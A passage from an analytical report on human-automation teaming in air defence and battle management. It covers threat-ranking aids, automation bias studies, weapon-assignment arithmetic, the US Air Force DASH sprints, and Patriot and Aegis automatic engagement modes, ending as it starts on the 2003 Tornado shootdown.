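Dimming had very little effect on which aircraft the users judged to be significant threats, though they seem to have found the dangerous ones sooner. The small effect on their judgments is reassuring, because an aid that changed those judgments could also have passed on its errors.

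St John and colleagues attribute the result partly to the users' distrust of the algorithm, which they checked from time to time. Such spot checks can reveal a broken aid but are unlikely to catch a good aid's rare mistakes. The aid in the base-rate example treats about 952 of 1,000 tracks as harmless, and one of those is hostile. An officer who examines 20 of them at random has a 2 per cent chance of finding it. If a fault made the aid misjudge one in ten of those tracks, the same number of checks would have an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one error.

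A dimmed attacker stays on the screen, where someone may still notice it turn towards the ship. The designers of the Navy prototype refused to let software hide tracks altogether, and this arithmetic supports that decision. However, the dimming experiment compared displays, so it does not show whether people make fewer spot checks as traffic increases.

### The order in which evidence arrives

The order in which cues arrive may affect a person's judgement, but it does not affect a weighted sum. Adelman and Bresnick (1995) tested Patriot officers on the Army's simulators at Fort Bliss, Texas, after an earlier study of the same problem, *Examining the effect of information sequence on Patriot air defense officers' judgments* (1992). Under certain conditions, officers who received the same information in a different order identified aircraft differently and took different engagement actions.

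A simple model shows how the order of cues can change an officer's judgement. Suppose an officer starts out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that an aircraft is hostile, and each new cue moves that estimate halfway towards 0 or 100 per cent. A suspicious cue raises it to 75 per cent, and a reassuring one then lowers it to 37.5. In the opposite order, the estimate falls to 25 per cent and then rises to 62.5. After the same two cues, the officer thinks the aircraft is probably not hostile in the first case and probably hostile in the second. In a correct probability calculation, each cue multiplies the odds by a fixed amount, so the order makes no difference.

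In this model the latest evidence counts most, which psychologists call recency. In the opposite effect, primacy, the earliest evidence counts most. Adelman's *Demonstrating the Effect of Context on the Information Processing of Patriot Air Defense Officers* reports support for both in Patriot crews. Officers kept their earlier view when they could explain the latest information away, but otherwise the latest information dominated. Individuals and two-person teams both showed order effects, so a second person at the console is not a reliable remedy.

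An officer who has decided that an aircraft is an airliner may hold that view through several unanswered radio warnings, because silence is easy to explain away. The officer may then change their mind at once when the aircraft turns on a fire-control radar, which is much harder to explain. This is also consistent with the behaviour of the Navy participants who found explanations for unexpected data.

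The order in which the officer sees the aid's label and the track data may also matter. An officer who sees "hostile" before looking at the track may explain away evidence that contradicts the label, while one who has already formed a view may explain away the label itself. The Patriot experiments did not test this, but it would be easy to test by varying when the label appears.

Adelman and Bresnick planned to study whether a different display could remove the order effect. Liebhaber and Feher suggested listing all the cues by importance. They conceded that this would not stop officers from relying on the first few items, which is one reason they added the bars. A list that put the newest cue at the top would probably strengthen the recency effect.

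### Directing the operator's attention

An officer with too many tracks to examine may benefit more from being shown where to look than from being told what each track is. *Human and Computer Task Allocation in Air Defense Systems*, a report for the US Army by Chinnis, Cohen and Bresnick, describes preliminary results on how people and computers should share the work. At high workload, human involvement brought its full benefit only if the computer directed the person to the problems it needed help with.

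Several of the same researchers later found a drawback to this approach. In *Real-Time Expert System Interfaces, Cognitive Processes, and Task Performance*, Adelman, Cohen and colleagues compared ways for operators to work with an expert system, which is software that applies rules taken from human specialists. Their results supported designing the interface to focus attention where it is needed most. But on less critical cases that were still important, operators did worse with such an interface than with one that left them more freedom.

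This is a serious problem for threat-ranking aids because ranking only shifts an officer's time from tracks lower on the list to those at the top. The example aircraft, with its medium score of 61, could wait a long time behind tracks that score in the seventies and eighties. While it waits, nobody asks the pilot to identify themselves, so the aid doesn't receive the answer that might settle the aircraft's score.

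One remedy is to raise a track's priority the longer it goes without attention, as Calfee and Rowe did in their simulated crew's message queues. The designer then has to decide how many minutes of neglect equal a given increase in danger. The officer never reaches the middle of the list if priority rises too slowly, but routine airliners interrupt work on real threats if it rises too fast.

### Following wrong advice

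*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; published in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2024) reports the largest experiment on automation bias in identifying aircraft. It surveyed about 9,000 adult members of the public in nine countries. Participants used the shapes of the wings and tail to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds, they saw ten aircraft for either 10 or 7 seconds each.

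After answering, a participant usually received advice that the survey attributed to an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The adviser had either completed extensive testing and training or was still going through it. The advice had a 50% chance of being right, and the participant could then change the answer.

Participants changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. They chose between two answers and the advice was random, so it contradicted their first answer about half the time. Assuming they rarely switched when the adviser agreed with them, they switched in about 46 per cent of disagreements. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, peaked at 25 per cent for those with somewhat more, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most.

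But switching is not always automation bias, because half the advice was right. Participants had correctly identified an average of only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft, and guessing would have given 2.5. Someone who has just learned they can't do a task is sensible to listen to an adviser said to be well trained. A trained air defence officer has better reasons to trust their own judgement.

The closest this experiment comes to testing heavier workload is its harder rounds, in which participants had less time or could see less of the aircraft. They switched more often in these rounds, by 3.5 percentage points after AI advice and 4.1 points after human advice, so the effect was no larger for AI advice. Switching more often may have been reasonable, since participants had less evidence of their own. The harder rounds always came last, so practice or fatigue could also have contributed.

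Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the public survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent of the easier rounds with AI advice, and the comparison group did so in 9.0 per cent. These percentages are based on all such rounds, including those in which the AI was right. Counting only the rounds in which it was wrong roughly doubles them, which fits the paper's adjusted estimates of 8.3 and 18.2 per cent.

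Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI may explain the gap, but say they can't prove it. The cadets also identified 77 per cent of practice aircraft correctly, against 52 per cent for the public. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, though a score from only five aircraft is a rough measure of ability. The public had taken the survey three years earlier, before most people had used AI chatbots.

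The paper also concludes that both groups rejected correct AI advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice, with rejection rates of about 44 and 45 per cent. This almost certainly misreads the data. Cadets received AI advice in 516 of the easier rounds, and it would have been right in about 258 of them. The paper counts 229 rejections of correct advice. These could all be real rejections only if cadets had at first got the aircraft wrong in nearly nine in ten of those 258 rounds. In most of the 229 cases, the cadet probably already had the right answer and so had nothing to change.

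The experiment covers only cases in which people accept a wrong recommendation, so it can't show how often they miss a threat because the aid gave no warning. In air defence, an officer could miss an attacker that the aid has dimmed or put at the bottom of the list, and may never form their own opinion of it to compare with the aid's ranking.

As aids improve, operators may become more likely to miss the errors that remain. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. An operator whose checks keep confirming the aid has less reason to spend time on them. Patriot's misclassification of allied aircraft in 2003 shows how serious an aid's errors can be.

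People can also disregard a machine that is right. Kahn and colleagues give the Vincennes as an example, arguing that Aegis correctly identified the airliner and the crew rejected its output. This reading is doubtful because the crew appear to have misread or misremembered correct altitude data, rather than considered the machine's conclusion and rejected it.

### Learned scores and explained alerts

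A neural network can learn the weights, so designers no longer have to choose them by hand. It adjusts its calculations until its outputs match a set of labelled examples. *Threat assessment model in air defense systems using Artificial Neural Networks* (Taşdemir and Atan, 2026) applies this technique to air defence. Such a network can learn that a descent matters more outside an air corridor than inside one, which a plain weighted sum can't represent.

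Real attacks are rare, so training examples for a neural network may have to come from simulations or experts' ratings. A network trained on experts' ratings reproduces the experts' beliefs, as the Navy's algorithm did. A network is also harder to explain than a weighted sum. Each cue adds a definite number of points to a weighted sum, which a display can show as bars, but the effect of a cue in a network depends on the other cues, so bars can only approximate it.

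Recent experiments on alerts that come with explanations are mainly from cybersecurity, where analysts also sort a few real threats from many false alarms. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) compares four styles of explanation for AI recommendations about security alerts. It counts how often people changed their first judgement after reading the explanation. Like the switching rate in the aircraft survey, this count doesn't distinguish changes for the better from changes for the worse.

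*Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), a study of alerts about cyberattacks on drones, uses a better method. It records operators' decisions before and after they see the AI's explanation. It then measures separately how often people who were wrong at first accept correct advice, and how often people who were right at first keep their answer when the AI is wrong. A fall in the second measure is a sign that operators are relying on the AI too much.

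The cadets did even better on the second measure. If their first answers in the easier rounds were as accurate as during practice, wrong AI advice contradicted a correct answer about 200 times, and the cadets switched to the AI's answer in 20 of those cases, or 10 per cent. The same rough calculation for the public gives about 35 per cent. A trial of a threat-ranking aid could use both measures at several levels of traffic to show directly whether officers check its advice less as they get busier.

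Explanations don't necessarily make people more careful. Kahn and colleagues warn that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. They report that the most effective designs encourage users to verify the output independently. For an air defence officer, however, verification takes up time that the aid was supposed to save.

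*Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control* (2025) compared ways to show users how certain the information was. Labels that were always visible produced the highest situation awareness, partly because users didn't have to move a pointer over a symbol to find the probability. The sample was small, and the result doesn't resolve the objection from Liebhaber and Feher's officers, who thought that numbers made a threat rating look more precise than it was.

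A label that read "hostile, 39 per cent" would at least show officers that the aid was more likely to be wrong than right. But the number would be correct only while about 2 per cent of the traffic was hostile. That proportion would rise when a raid began, and until the aid's estimate of it was updated, the label would make real attackers look much less dangerous than they were.

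## Aids that assign weapons and propose courses of action

Even with a threat ranking, the crew must decide whether to fire at each track and with which weapon. Some aids recommend a weapon for each target and others propose a whole plan, which a person then approves, changes or rejects. In a missile raid the choice is largely arithmetic, which software does far faster than people. But the software relies on a description of the targets, and if that description is wrong, the recommendation will probably be wrong too.

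### The weapon assignment problem

Each target *i* has a value *Vᵢ*, the damage it would do if it survived, and weapon *j* has a probability *pᵢⱼ* of destroying it. The aid looks for the assignment that minimises

Σᵢ *Vᵢ* ∏ⱼ (1 − *pᵢⱼ*)

The product covers only the weapons assigned to target *i*, and each weapon can be assigned to only one target. Each factor is the chance that one weapon misses, so the product is the chance that they all miss. The sum is the expected damage from the targets that get through.

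For example, two missiles, one with a value of 10 and the other with a value of 6, are approaching a ship. The ship has three interceptors, each with a 0.7 chance of destroying either missile. If it fires two at the first missile and one at the second, the expected value of the missiles that survive is (10 × 0.3 × 0.3) + (6 × 0.3) = 0.9 + 1.8 = 2.7.

| Interceptors on the missile worth 10 | Interceptors on the missile worth 6 | Expected damage |
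|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 6.27 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.70 |
| 1 | 2 | 3.54 |
| 0 | 3 | 10.16 |

An aid can find the best plan here by placing one interceptor at a time wherever it prevents the most damage. The first goes to the more valuable missile, where it prevents 7 points of damage, compared with 4.2 on the other missile. A second interceptor on the more valuable missile would prevent only 2.1 more points, so the next one goes to the other missile. The last goes to the more valuable missile, where it prevents 2.1 points rather than 1.26.

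This shortcut works when all the weapons are equally good against a given target, but it can fail badly when they differ. For example, two missiles, A and B, might each threaten 10 points of damage. An interceptor has a 0.9 chance of stopping A and a 0.8 chance of stopping B, while a gun has a 0.8 chance of stopping A but only a 0.1 chance of stopping B. The shortcut assigns the interceptor to A and then the gun to B, where the gun now prevents slightly more damage than it would at A. This prevents 10 points of damage on average, while assigning the interceptor to B and the gun to A would prevent 16.

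Checking every plan would avoid this mistake but quickly becomes impossible as the numbers of missiles and interceptors grow. With 24 missiles and 40 interceptors that all differ from one another, there are 24⁴⁰ possible assignments, or about 10⁵⁵. Designers therefore use search methods that find a good plan quickly but may miss the best one.

The formula also covers only a single volley. It does not account for the benefit of keeping interceptors back for a second wave, or of firing one, seeing whether it hits and then firing another. Designers have to add these considerations or leave them to the crew.

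### Where the inputs come from

The ship's records show how many interceptors it has left. Most of the other inputs come from situation assessment, in which the crew and sensors have to establish how many targets there are, what type each one is and where it is heading. The kill probabilities depend on this assessment too, since an interceptor's chance of a kill varies with the target's speed, range and manoeuvres. The values also reflect a commander's judgement, for example about how much more a carrier matters than an escort.

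Some errors in these inputs raise expected damage more than others. If the crew mixes up the two missiles in the first example, the aid recommends the reverse allocation and expected damage rises from 2.7 to 3.54. If the missile worth 10 is really a decoy, the aid assigns two interceptors to it and only one to the real missile, which leaves 1.8 points of expected damage. Assigning all three to the real missile would have reduced that to 0.16.

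The formula also assumes that interceptors miss independently. If jamming defeats every interceptor in one engagement out of five, and each has a 0.875 chance of a kill otherwise, the average kill probability is still 0.7. But two interceptors both miss 21 per cent of the time instead of 9 per cent, so the aid overestimates the benefit of the second shot.

The basic formula has no penalty for shooting down a friendly aircraft, so designers have to add one. Suppose a hostile aircraft that survives does 10 points of damage and the loss of a friendly one counts as 40. If *q* is the chance that a contact is hostile, its value in the formula becomes 10*q* − 40(1 − *q*), which is positive only if *q* is above 0.8. Below that, the best plan is not to fire at the contact.

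In the invented IFF example from the Gettysburg discussion, a missing reply meant a 93 per cent chance that a contact was hostile if the IFF system was working properly, and 45 per cent if it was faulty. With these costs, the contact's value is 6.5 in the first case and −17.5 in the second. An aid with an interceptor to spare would recommend firing in the first case and holding fire in the second, although the contact behaved the same way in both. An aid that had no data about the fault would recommend firing in both cases, and a better assignment method can't correct this kind of mistake.

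### The Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprints

The US Air Force has tested aids of this kind since 2025 in a series of two-week events called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). At each event, teams of programmers write software alongside serving battle managers, who then try it in a simulated battle. A squadron at Nellis Air Force Base, Nevada, runs the events at unclassified sites in Las Vegas so that companies and allies can take part.

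The events follow an Air Force model that divides command and control into 52 decisions, 13 of them in battle management. Each decision leads into the next, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces* (2025). The 2025 sprints covered three in sequence: whether to act on something, which weapon or other asset to use, and how to build the whole operation around it.

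These battle managers mostly planned strikes and other operations in which they had minutes to work. Like air defence crews, they matched weapons to targets, but an air defence crew may have only seconds and often has to decide first whether the target is an enemy.

### DASH 1: deciding what to act on

In April 2025 four companies and a military team built tools for the first of the three decisions. The tools recommended actions that were possible, permissible and desirable, from attacking a target to rescuing or resupplying a friendly unit. Henley (2025), in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, describes how American and Canadian battle managers first worked through a combat scenario with their usual tools, then similar scenarios with the new software.

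Colonel Christopher Cannon, who led the Air Force team in charge, said the average decision time of people using the software fell seven-fold. This figure measures people and software together, so it presumably includes at least some of the time people spent reading and judging the software's suggestions. Of all the numbers from the series, it is the most direct evidence of whether such aids help a crew.

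Cannon's other two figures describe the software alone. It responded to more than twice as many problems as people did without it and generated three times as many valid solutions, which implies at most one and a half times as many valid solutions per problem. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making 'seven-fold' in Air Force experiment* reported that the tools had doubled the number of problems people could address. This is a stronger claim than Cannon's, because software can respond to problems that no person has time to look at.

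The crews always worked without the software first, so practice could explain some of the improvement, though probably not a seven-fold change. The second set of scenarios may also have been easier. Operators had helped to refine the tools during the sprint, so the tools would have suited them better than a new crew. The Air Force did not publish the number of crews or the spread of their times. Cannon said the software's error rate was similar to the human rate, but he didn't give either figure.

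### DASH 2: matching weapons to targets

The second sprint, in July 2025, addressed a problem close to weapon assignment. Six companies and a military team wrote software that ranked the available weapons and supporting assets for each target. According to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), the scenario was an offensive one in which aircraft enter enemy territory, attack and leave. The assets included Army missile defence batteries, Navy destroyers, satellites and cyber weapons.

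Matching weapons to targets is slow because one target may need several resources at once. Captain Steven Mohan, one of the battle managers, gave the example of a weapon on one aircraft, a second weapon on another, an intelligence aircraft and a data link. An aid that adds up miss probabilities does not capture such combinations unless its designers treat each one as a single option.

Officials then published seemingly inconsistent figures for the software's speed. Major General Robert Claude, quoted in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, said that an algorithm took about eight seconds to produce 10 options, while operators took 16 minutes to produce three. That makes the software 120 times faster per set of options. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* gives the software's time as 10 seconds, which barely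 changes the comparison.

Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reported that the machine was about 400 times faster. That figure matches Claude's numbers if it measures time per option, since the crew took 320 seconds per option and the machine took 0.8 seconds. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reported recommendations in under 10 seconds and 30 times more options than human-only teams. Colonel John Ohlund, who had taken over from Cannon, told DefenseScoop that recommendations came 16 times faster.

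| Published figure | What it appears to measure |
|---|---|
| 8 seconds against 16 minutes | Time to produce one set of options, software against crew (120 times faster) |
| 10 options against 3 | Size of one set (3.3 times larger) |
| About 400 times faster | Time per option |
| 16 times faster | Time to make recommendations; Ohlund did not define the baseline |
| 30 times more options | Output of the software against human-only teams; the release does not define the period or explain how it combined the tools |
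| About 10 minutes | One airman's estimate of the whole process without the software |

The 16-fold figure is the hardest to reconcile with the others. If the software took 10 seconds, a crew 16 times slower would need only 2 minutes 40 seconds, far less than either Claude or the airman reported. The figure may be an average across all seven tools, some of them slow. Or it may include the time people spent on the recommendations, since a crew that went from 16 minutes to one would be 16 times faster. This second reading is a guess, because Ohlund attributed the gain to the machines' recommendations.

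The 30-fold figure doesn't follow from a comparison of 10 options with three either. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If that were 30 times the human output, people would have produced about 10 options per problem. The other tools may have produced far fewer, which would lower the average.

No crew can use 300 options for one target, because an officer who spent five seconds on each would need 25 minutes. The software ranked the options, so the officer could start at the top, but then the quality of the ranking matters much more than the length of the list.

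#### The time needed to check an option

Some of the options would not have worked. Claude gave the example of an infrared-guided weapon proposed for a target under cloud, which could prevent the weapon from detecting it. Ohlund said that a single correction, which the team had not made during the test, would have raised the share of valid recommendations by one company's tool from about 70 per cent to more than 90.

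If 70 per cent of the options are valid, an officer who checks them one by one will check an average of 1.43 (1/0.7) to find a valid one. If each check takes 30 seconds, the officer waits about 51 seconds for a usable option, including the eight seconds the machine takes. This is 19 times faster than 16 minutes. If each check takes two minutes, the wait is about three minutes, which is only five times faster. Cutting the machine's time from eight seconds to one would save only seven seconds in either case.

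This calculation assumes that the officer catches every bad option, which may be optimistic. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that the software made him think of space, naval and cyber assets he would not have considered, but that he lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems. The software may therefore help most when it proposes unfamiliar assets, but operators are least able to check those proposals.

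The final demonstrations compared people working alone with people using the software. The official account doesn't give a time or an error rate for the people who used it. The airman in DefenseScoop's report said only that the process became much faster than his 10-minute baseline. The precise figures from DASH 2 therefore mostly measure how quickly software can produce a list.

### DASH 3: building courses of action

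The third sprint took place in September 2025, with operators from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. Six companies and a military team built software that proposed complete courses of action. A course of action might include a bomber's route, its refuelling, the jamming of enemy radars and the timing of each step.

The results appeared in January 2026 in an official release on DVIDS, the US military's media distribution service. People took about 19 minutes to generate courses of action, and evaluators judged 48 per cent of their options viable and tactically valid. The best software tool reached 97 per cent. Ohlund said the tools produced plans in under a minute and were "up to 90% faster" than traditional methods. These two claims are slightly inconsistent, because a 90 per cent cut from 19 minutes leaves almost two minutes.

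The comparison is between the best tool and people in general. Picking the best of several scores once they are known exaggerates how good the winner is. For instance, if seven tools each had a true success rate of 80 per cent and evaluators judged 30 options from each, the highest score would average about 89 per cent by luck alone. Luck of this kind can't explain the whole gap between 48 and 97, but an average across all the tools, which the release doesn't give, would have been a fairer comparison with an average across people.

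Ohlund told Breaking Defense about further problems (*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*). The organisers had deliberately chosen unfamiliar problems that involved several services, and the operators had an hour to solve them. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone had about 20 pages to read beforehand, including tables of missile and jammer performance, and people forgot or misremembered much of this under pressure.

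The winning company, by contrast, had reformatted all the data in the briefing package and translated the package's written guidance into a form its software could use. This preparation was legitimate, and a real command system would need something similar, but the 97 per cent score depends on it as well as on the algorithm. Sudden changes to the data during a battle could lower the score unless the software could process them automatically.

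The operators also used unclassified approximations of the networks and performance data they knew from their jobs. Experienced people can lose much of their advantage when the numbers they learned no longer apply. The 48 per cent figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often a trained crew produces a workable plan for a familiar task.

Few of the problems resembled air defence. The problems included planning an airstrike, moving aircraft away from a damaged base, investigating an odd electromagnetic signal and protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship. Of these, only the last sounds close to what an Aegis or Patriot crew does.

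The share of viable options is also a poor measure of whether a crew would have ended up with a good plan. If a crew produces three options, as in DASH 2, and each independently has a 48 per cent chance of being viable, at least one will be viable 86 per cent of the time, but the crew still has to pick a viable one. A viable plan may also be a poor one, for example if it uses twice as many missiles as necessary.

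The organisers reported no hallucinations (invented or irrelevant output from the AI). This is encouraging but doesn't rule out ordinary errors such as the infrared weapon in DASH 2. DASH 3 was a weak test of that problem. In the official release, Ohlund said weather was not a primary focus, and staff introduced airfield closures and delays by hand because the simulation could not fully include weather. However, Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who commanded the squadron at Nellis, told SIGNAL Media for *Navigating 'Human-in-the-Loop' and 'Human-on-the-Loop'* that weather was a key focus.

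First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, called some of the software's plans "80% solutions" and said they gave her a starting point. Her account suggests that people improved the software's drafts, which helps correct the headline comparison. The official figures don't show how long the revisions took or how good the finished plans were.

Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use.

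### The combined experiment of May 2026

In May 2026 the Air Force connected tools for all three decisions in an event called the Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (MASH). One tool recommended actions against a target, the next ranked ways to carry them out, and the last added the support each option needed (Henley, *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*). Six companies and a military team took part, and a program from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between tools from different companies. Members of the Space Force worked as operators for the first time.

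Joining the tools saves people from copying one tool's output into the next, but it can also pass errors between them. If each of three tools is right 90 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right only 73 per cent of the time. Even at 97 per cent each, the figure is 91 per cent. An operator who saw only the finished plan might not notice that the first tool had picked the wrong target.

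The main published result comes from one officer, Captain Adam Sochia, who said that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking a week earlier, and that with the tool they completed five or six in that time. This suggests a gain for people using the software roughly similar to the seven-fold one in DASH 1. But it comes from one team that had spent a week practising while programmers sitting behind the operators improved the tools. The official account doesn't show how many of the extra plans were sound.

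Ohlund was more cautious in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026). He said analysis was still under way and initial trends resembled the earlier results.

### The July 2026 sprint and the missing workload data

Another sprint followed in July 2026. In *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, published that September, Henley reports that a Space Force officer led the crew and that the rules of engagement changed during the scenarios. Such changes are a good test for planning software because they can rule out a plan that was allowed minutes earlier. Ohlund said the experiments were moving towards ambiguous problems without a perfect answer.

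Laboratory software assessed runs with and without the companies' tools in real time and showed the results to programmers and operators. Immediate feedback helps programmers improve their tools quickly, but it makes the results harder to interpret because people who can see their own scores may change how they work. The published account includes no scores.

It also gives no workload figures. Elizabeth Frost, who led the laboratory's part in the sprint, said that a well-designed team of people and machines can free up an operator's "cognitive resources". According to a photograph caption in Air Combat Command's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (2026), specialists were analysing operator workload data on 22 July. The Air Force had also collected workload data during DASH 2. Its official accounts of these events give no NASA-TLX scores, secondary-task results or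 other measurements that would let an outsider check the claim.

These aids could plausibly reduce workload, since the software does much of the searching and calculation. But the operator has to read and check the options, and may also have to take on more work. If Sochia's team really handled five or six taskings in the time of one, each took less effort, but the hour as a whole may have been just as demanding. A crew that used the time saved to check one plan thoroughly would produce less but might make fewer mistakes.

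Ohlund expects people to move from being "in the loop", where they help to create the options, to being "on the loop", where the computer recommends, sorts and sequences everything and the person makes some final decisions. Operators who build a plan have to learn where the fuel, weapons and threats are. If they are given a finished plan, they can skip much of that and may then know too little to recognise a bad one.

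### Wrong recommendations in controlled studies

The reported results of the sprints don't show how often operators accepted bad options. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) examined this in *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*. Eighteen people decided which friendly unit should engage which enemy target, both manually and with four kinds of aid. One kind organised the relevant information, and the other three recommended choices, some more directively than others. The aids were correct either 60 or 80 per cent of the time.

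When the aids were right, people decided faster than they did manually. When the more reliable aids were wrong, people who received recommendations lost more accuracy than people who received organised information. When the less reliable aids were wrong, both kinds of help reduced accuracy. The researchers advised designers who can't guarantee reliable recommendations to give users organised information, or at least a way to inspect the raw data.

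The likely reason is that a recommendation lets a person skip the comparison that would have exposed the error. People may also check an aid less when it is more reliable, as in the research that Lyell and Coiera reviewed. However, the participants performed a simple laboratory task, and trained officers may know more independent ways to spot a bad recommendation.

Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* and found a similar pattern. With more automation, people performed better while it worked but coped worse when it failed. This disadvantage was most likely when automation moved from analysing information to selecting actions. Jamieson and Skraaning's doubts about using such models for complex systems also apply here, because most of the evidence comes from laboratory tasks.

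A later experiment on a task closer to air defence had a more favourable result. In *The Benefits and Costs of Low and High Degree of Automation* (2020), Tatasciore and colleagues had students follow contacts in a simulated submarine control room. Some had an aid that gathered and analysed information, and others had one that recommended decisions. The recommendations improved performance and lowered workload, and they reduced situation awareness no more than the information aid did. Late in the task, some participants began receiving wrong recommendations but still managed to work without them.

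The two experiments conflict less than they seem to, because they measured different things. Rovira and colleagues mixed wrong recommendations with right ones and measured the decisions people made when the recommendations were wrong. Tatasciore and colleagues introduced the failure late and examined how well people resumed the work. Someone could accept the first few bad recommendations and still recover well afterwards, but in air defence, accepting even one can bring down a friendly aircraft.

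The Air Force could test this in a future sprint by mixing a few unworkable options in with the good ones and counting how many the operators approve at two or three levels of workload. The infrared weapon under cloud would be a good one to include, because anyone who checks the weather would easily see the error, but the ranking doesn't show it.

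## Systems that engage automatically and the people who supervise them

A Patriot battery in automatic mode fires at a target that meets its criteria unless an operator stops it, whereas an operator must approve a decision aid's plan before it is carried out. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Several official bodies investigated and described in some detail what the people supervising the automated weapons knew and did.

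### What the crew and the computer decide in each mode

Each Patriot battery relies on two operators to handle the flow of information, a manager at Raytheon, the system's main contractor, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*. The operators' screens show a map of the sky with icons for friends, foes and unknowns.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, has worked on Patriot for more than 35 years. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he divides an engagement into four steps: establishing what an object is and whose it is, judging whether it is hostile, deciding whether to fire, and firing. In both automatic and semi-automatic mode, the radar detects and classifies the object, and the operators are supposed to add what they know from other sources and apply the rules of engagement. The decision to fire requires an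 operator's approval only in semi-automatic mode. In either mode, the operator can abort a missile in flight.

Identification has a separate setting. With manual identification, an operator judges each track from its location, speed, emissions and IFF reply, while with automatic identification, the computer assigns the identity from the same evidence. In semi-automatic engagement, the computer also picks out and ranks the threats, so an operator who approves a launch may be relying on an identity the computer assigned. The approval step protects a friendly aircraft only if the operator knows something the computer did not take into account or notices that the evidence doesn't support the assigned identity.

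A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode was adapted from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Once someone had given Safeguard permission to engage, its computer ran the battle largely without human input. Safeguard was meant to work far above any airliners, in a nuclear war where a mistaken launch would have been a minor concern, whereas Patriot works much lower, among friendly aircraft.

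When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. That changed after crews used the mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn and colleagues quote Army guidance from 2002 that made automatic engagement the default. Hawley's main complaint is that operators can turn the mode on or off but, once it is on, have few ways to influence which tracks it engages.

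Cummings and colleagues reported that, in automatic mode, operators have only about 15 seconds to reject the computer's decision. The crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

### How Aegis crews set conditions in advance

Aegis can also fire without an order for each target, but its crews have more settings to choose from, each a set of conditions that the Navy calls a doctrine. Kahn and colleagues match the doctrines to Patriot's modes roughly as follows.

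| What the system does | Patriot | Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves identification to the operator | Manual identification | Manual identification |
| Identifies tracks | One automatic identification mode | Separate doctrines for sending IFF challenges within a chosen area, assigning identities and removing false tracks |
| Picks out threats and waits for a person to fire | Semi-automatic engagement | Auto SM |
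| Fires unless a person stops it | Automatic engagement | Auto-Special |

An Aegis crew can switch on the three identification doctrines separately or together. For example, it could let the computer challenge every aircraft in one sector while people still decide what each aircraft is.

Setting the conditions for automatic engagement in advance lets officers make the decision while they have time to think, consult the flight schedule and debate it. But the conditions can go out of date. If a doctrine treats fast contacts from the east as missiles, someone has to remember to change it before a friendly pilot returns from that direction.

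Kahn and colleagues argue that Army guidance and training favoured the system's decisions, while the Navy's favoured human decisions. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help identify a track, and they can do it by hand even when the automatic settings are on. A 1991 Navy training manual warned that IFF equipment might be faulty.

However, under the same passage of the manual, crews are to assume that a contact is an enemy if time is short and it has not sent the correct reply. In an emergency, a person following the Navy's instructions could therefore treat a silent friendly aircraft much as Patriot's software would. The comparison also rests on very few accidents, and the two services differ in staffing as well as attitude. A cruiser has a whole team for air defence, while a Patriot battery has two operators.

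People on an Aegis ship also depend on automation that they may not notice. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis worked correctly on the Vincennes, but *Machine Failing*, an article on how software contributes to military accidents, describes a reconstruction by Captain Kristen Ann Dotterway that suggests otherwise. The Vincennes first tracked the airliner as number 4474. Aegis may then have automatically switched the airliner to 4131, the number another American ship had given it, and reused 4474 for a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier. Crew members who asked about 4474 would have received data on the Navy aircraft, which really was descending, instead of the airliner.

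If this is right, it explains how several people could make the same mistake. The system had no alert for a changed track number. Having a person decide whether to fire would not have helped, because the automation that misled the crew only managed track numbers.

### The Tornado, 23 March 2003

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF's inquiry, describes what happened to the second of two Tornados returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait at 2.48 a.m. local time.

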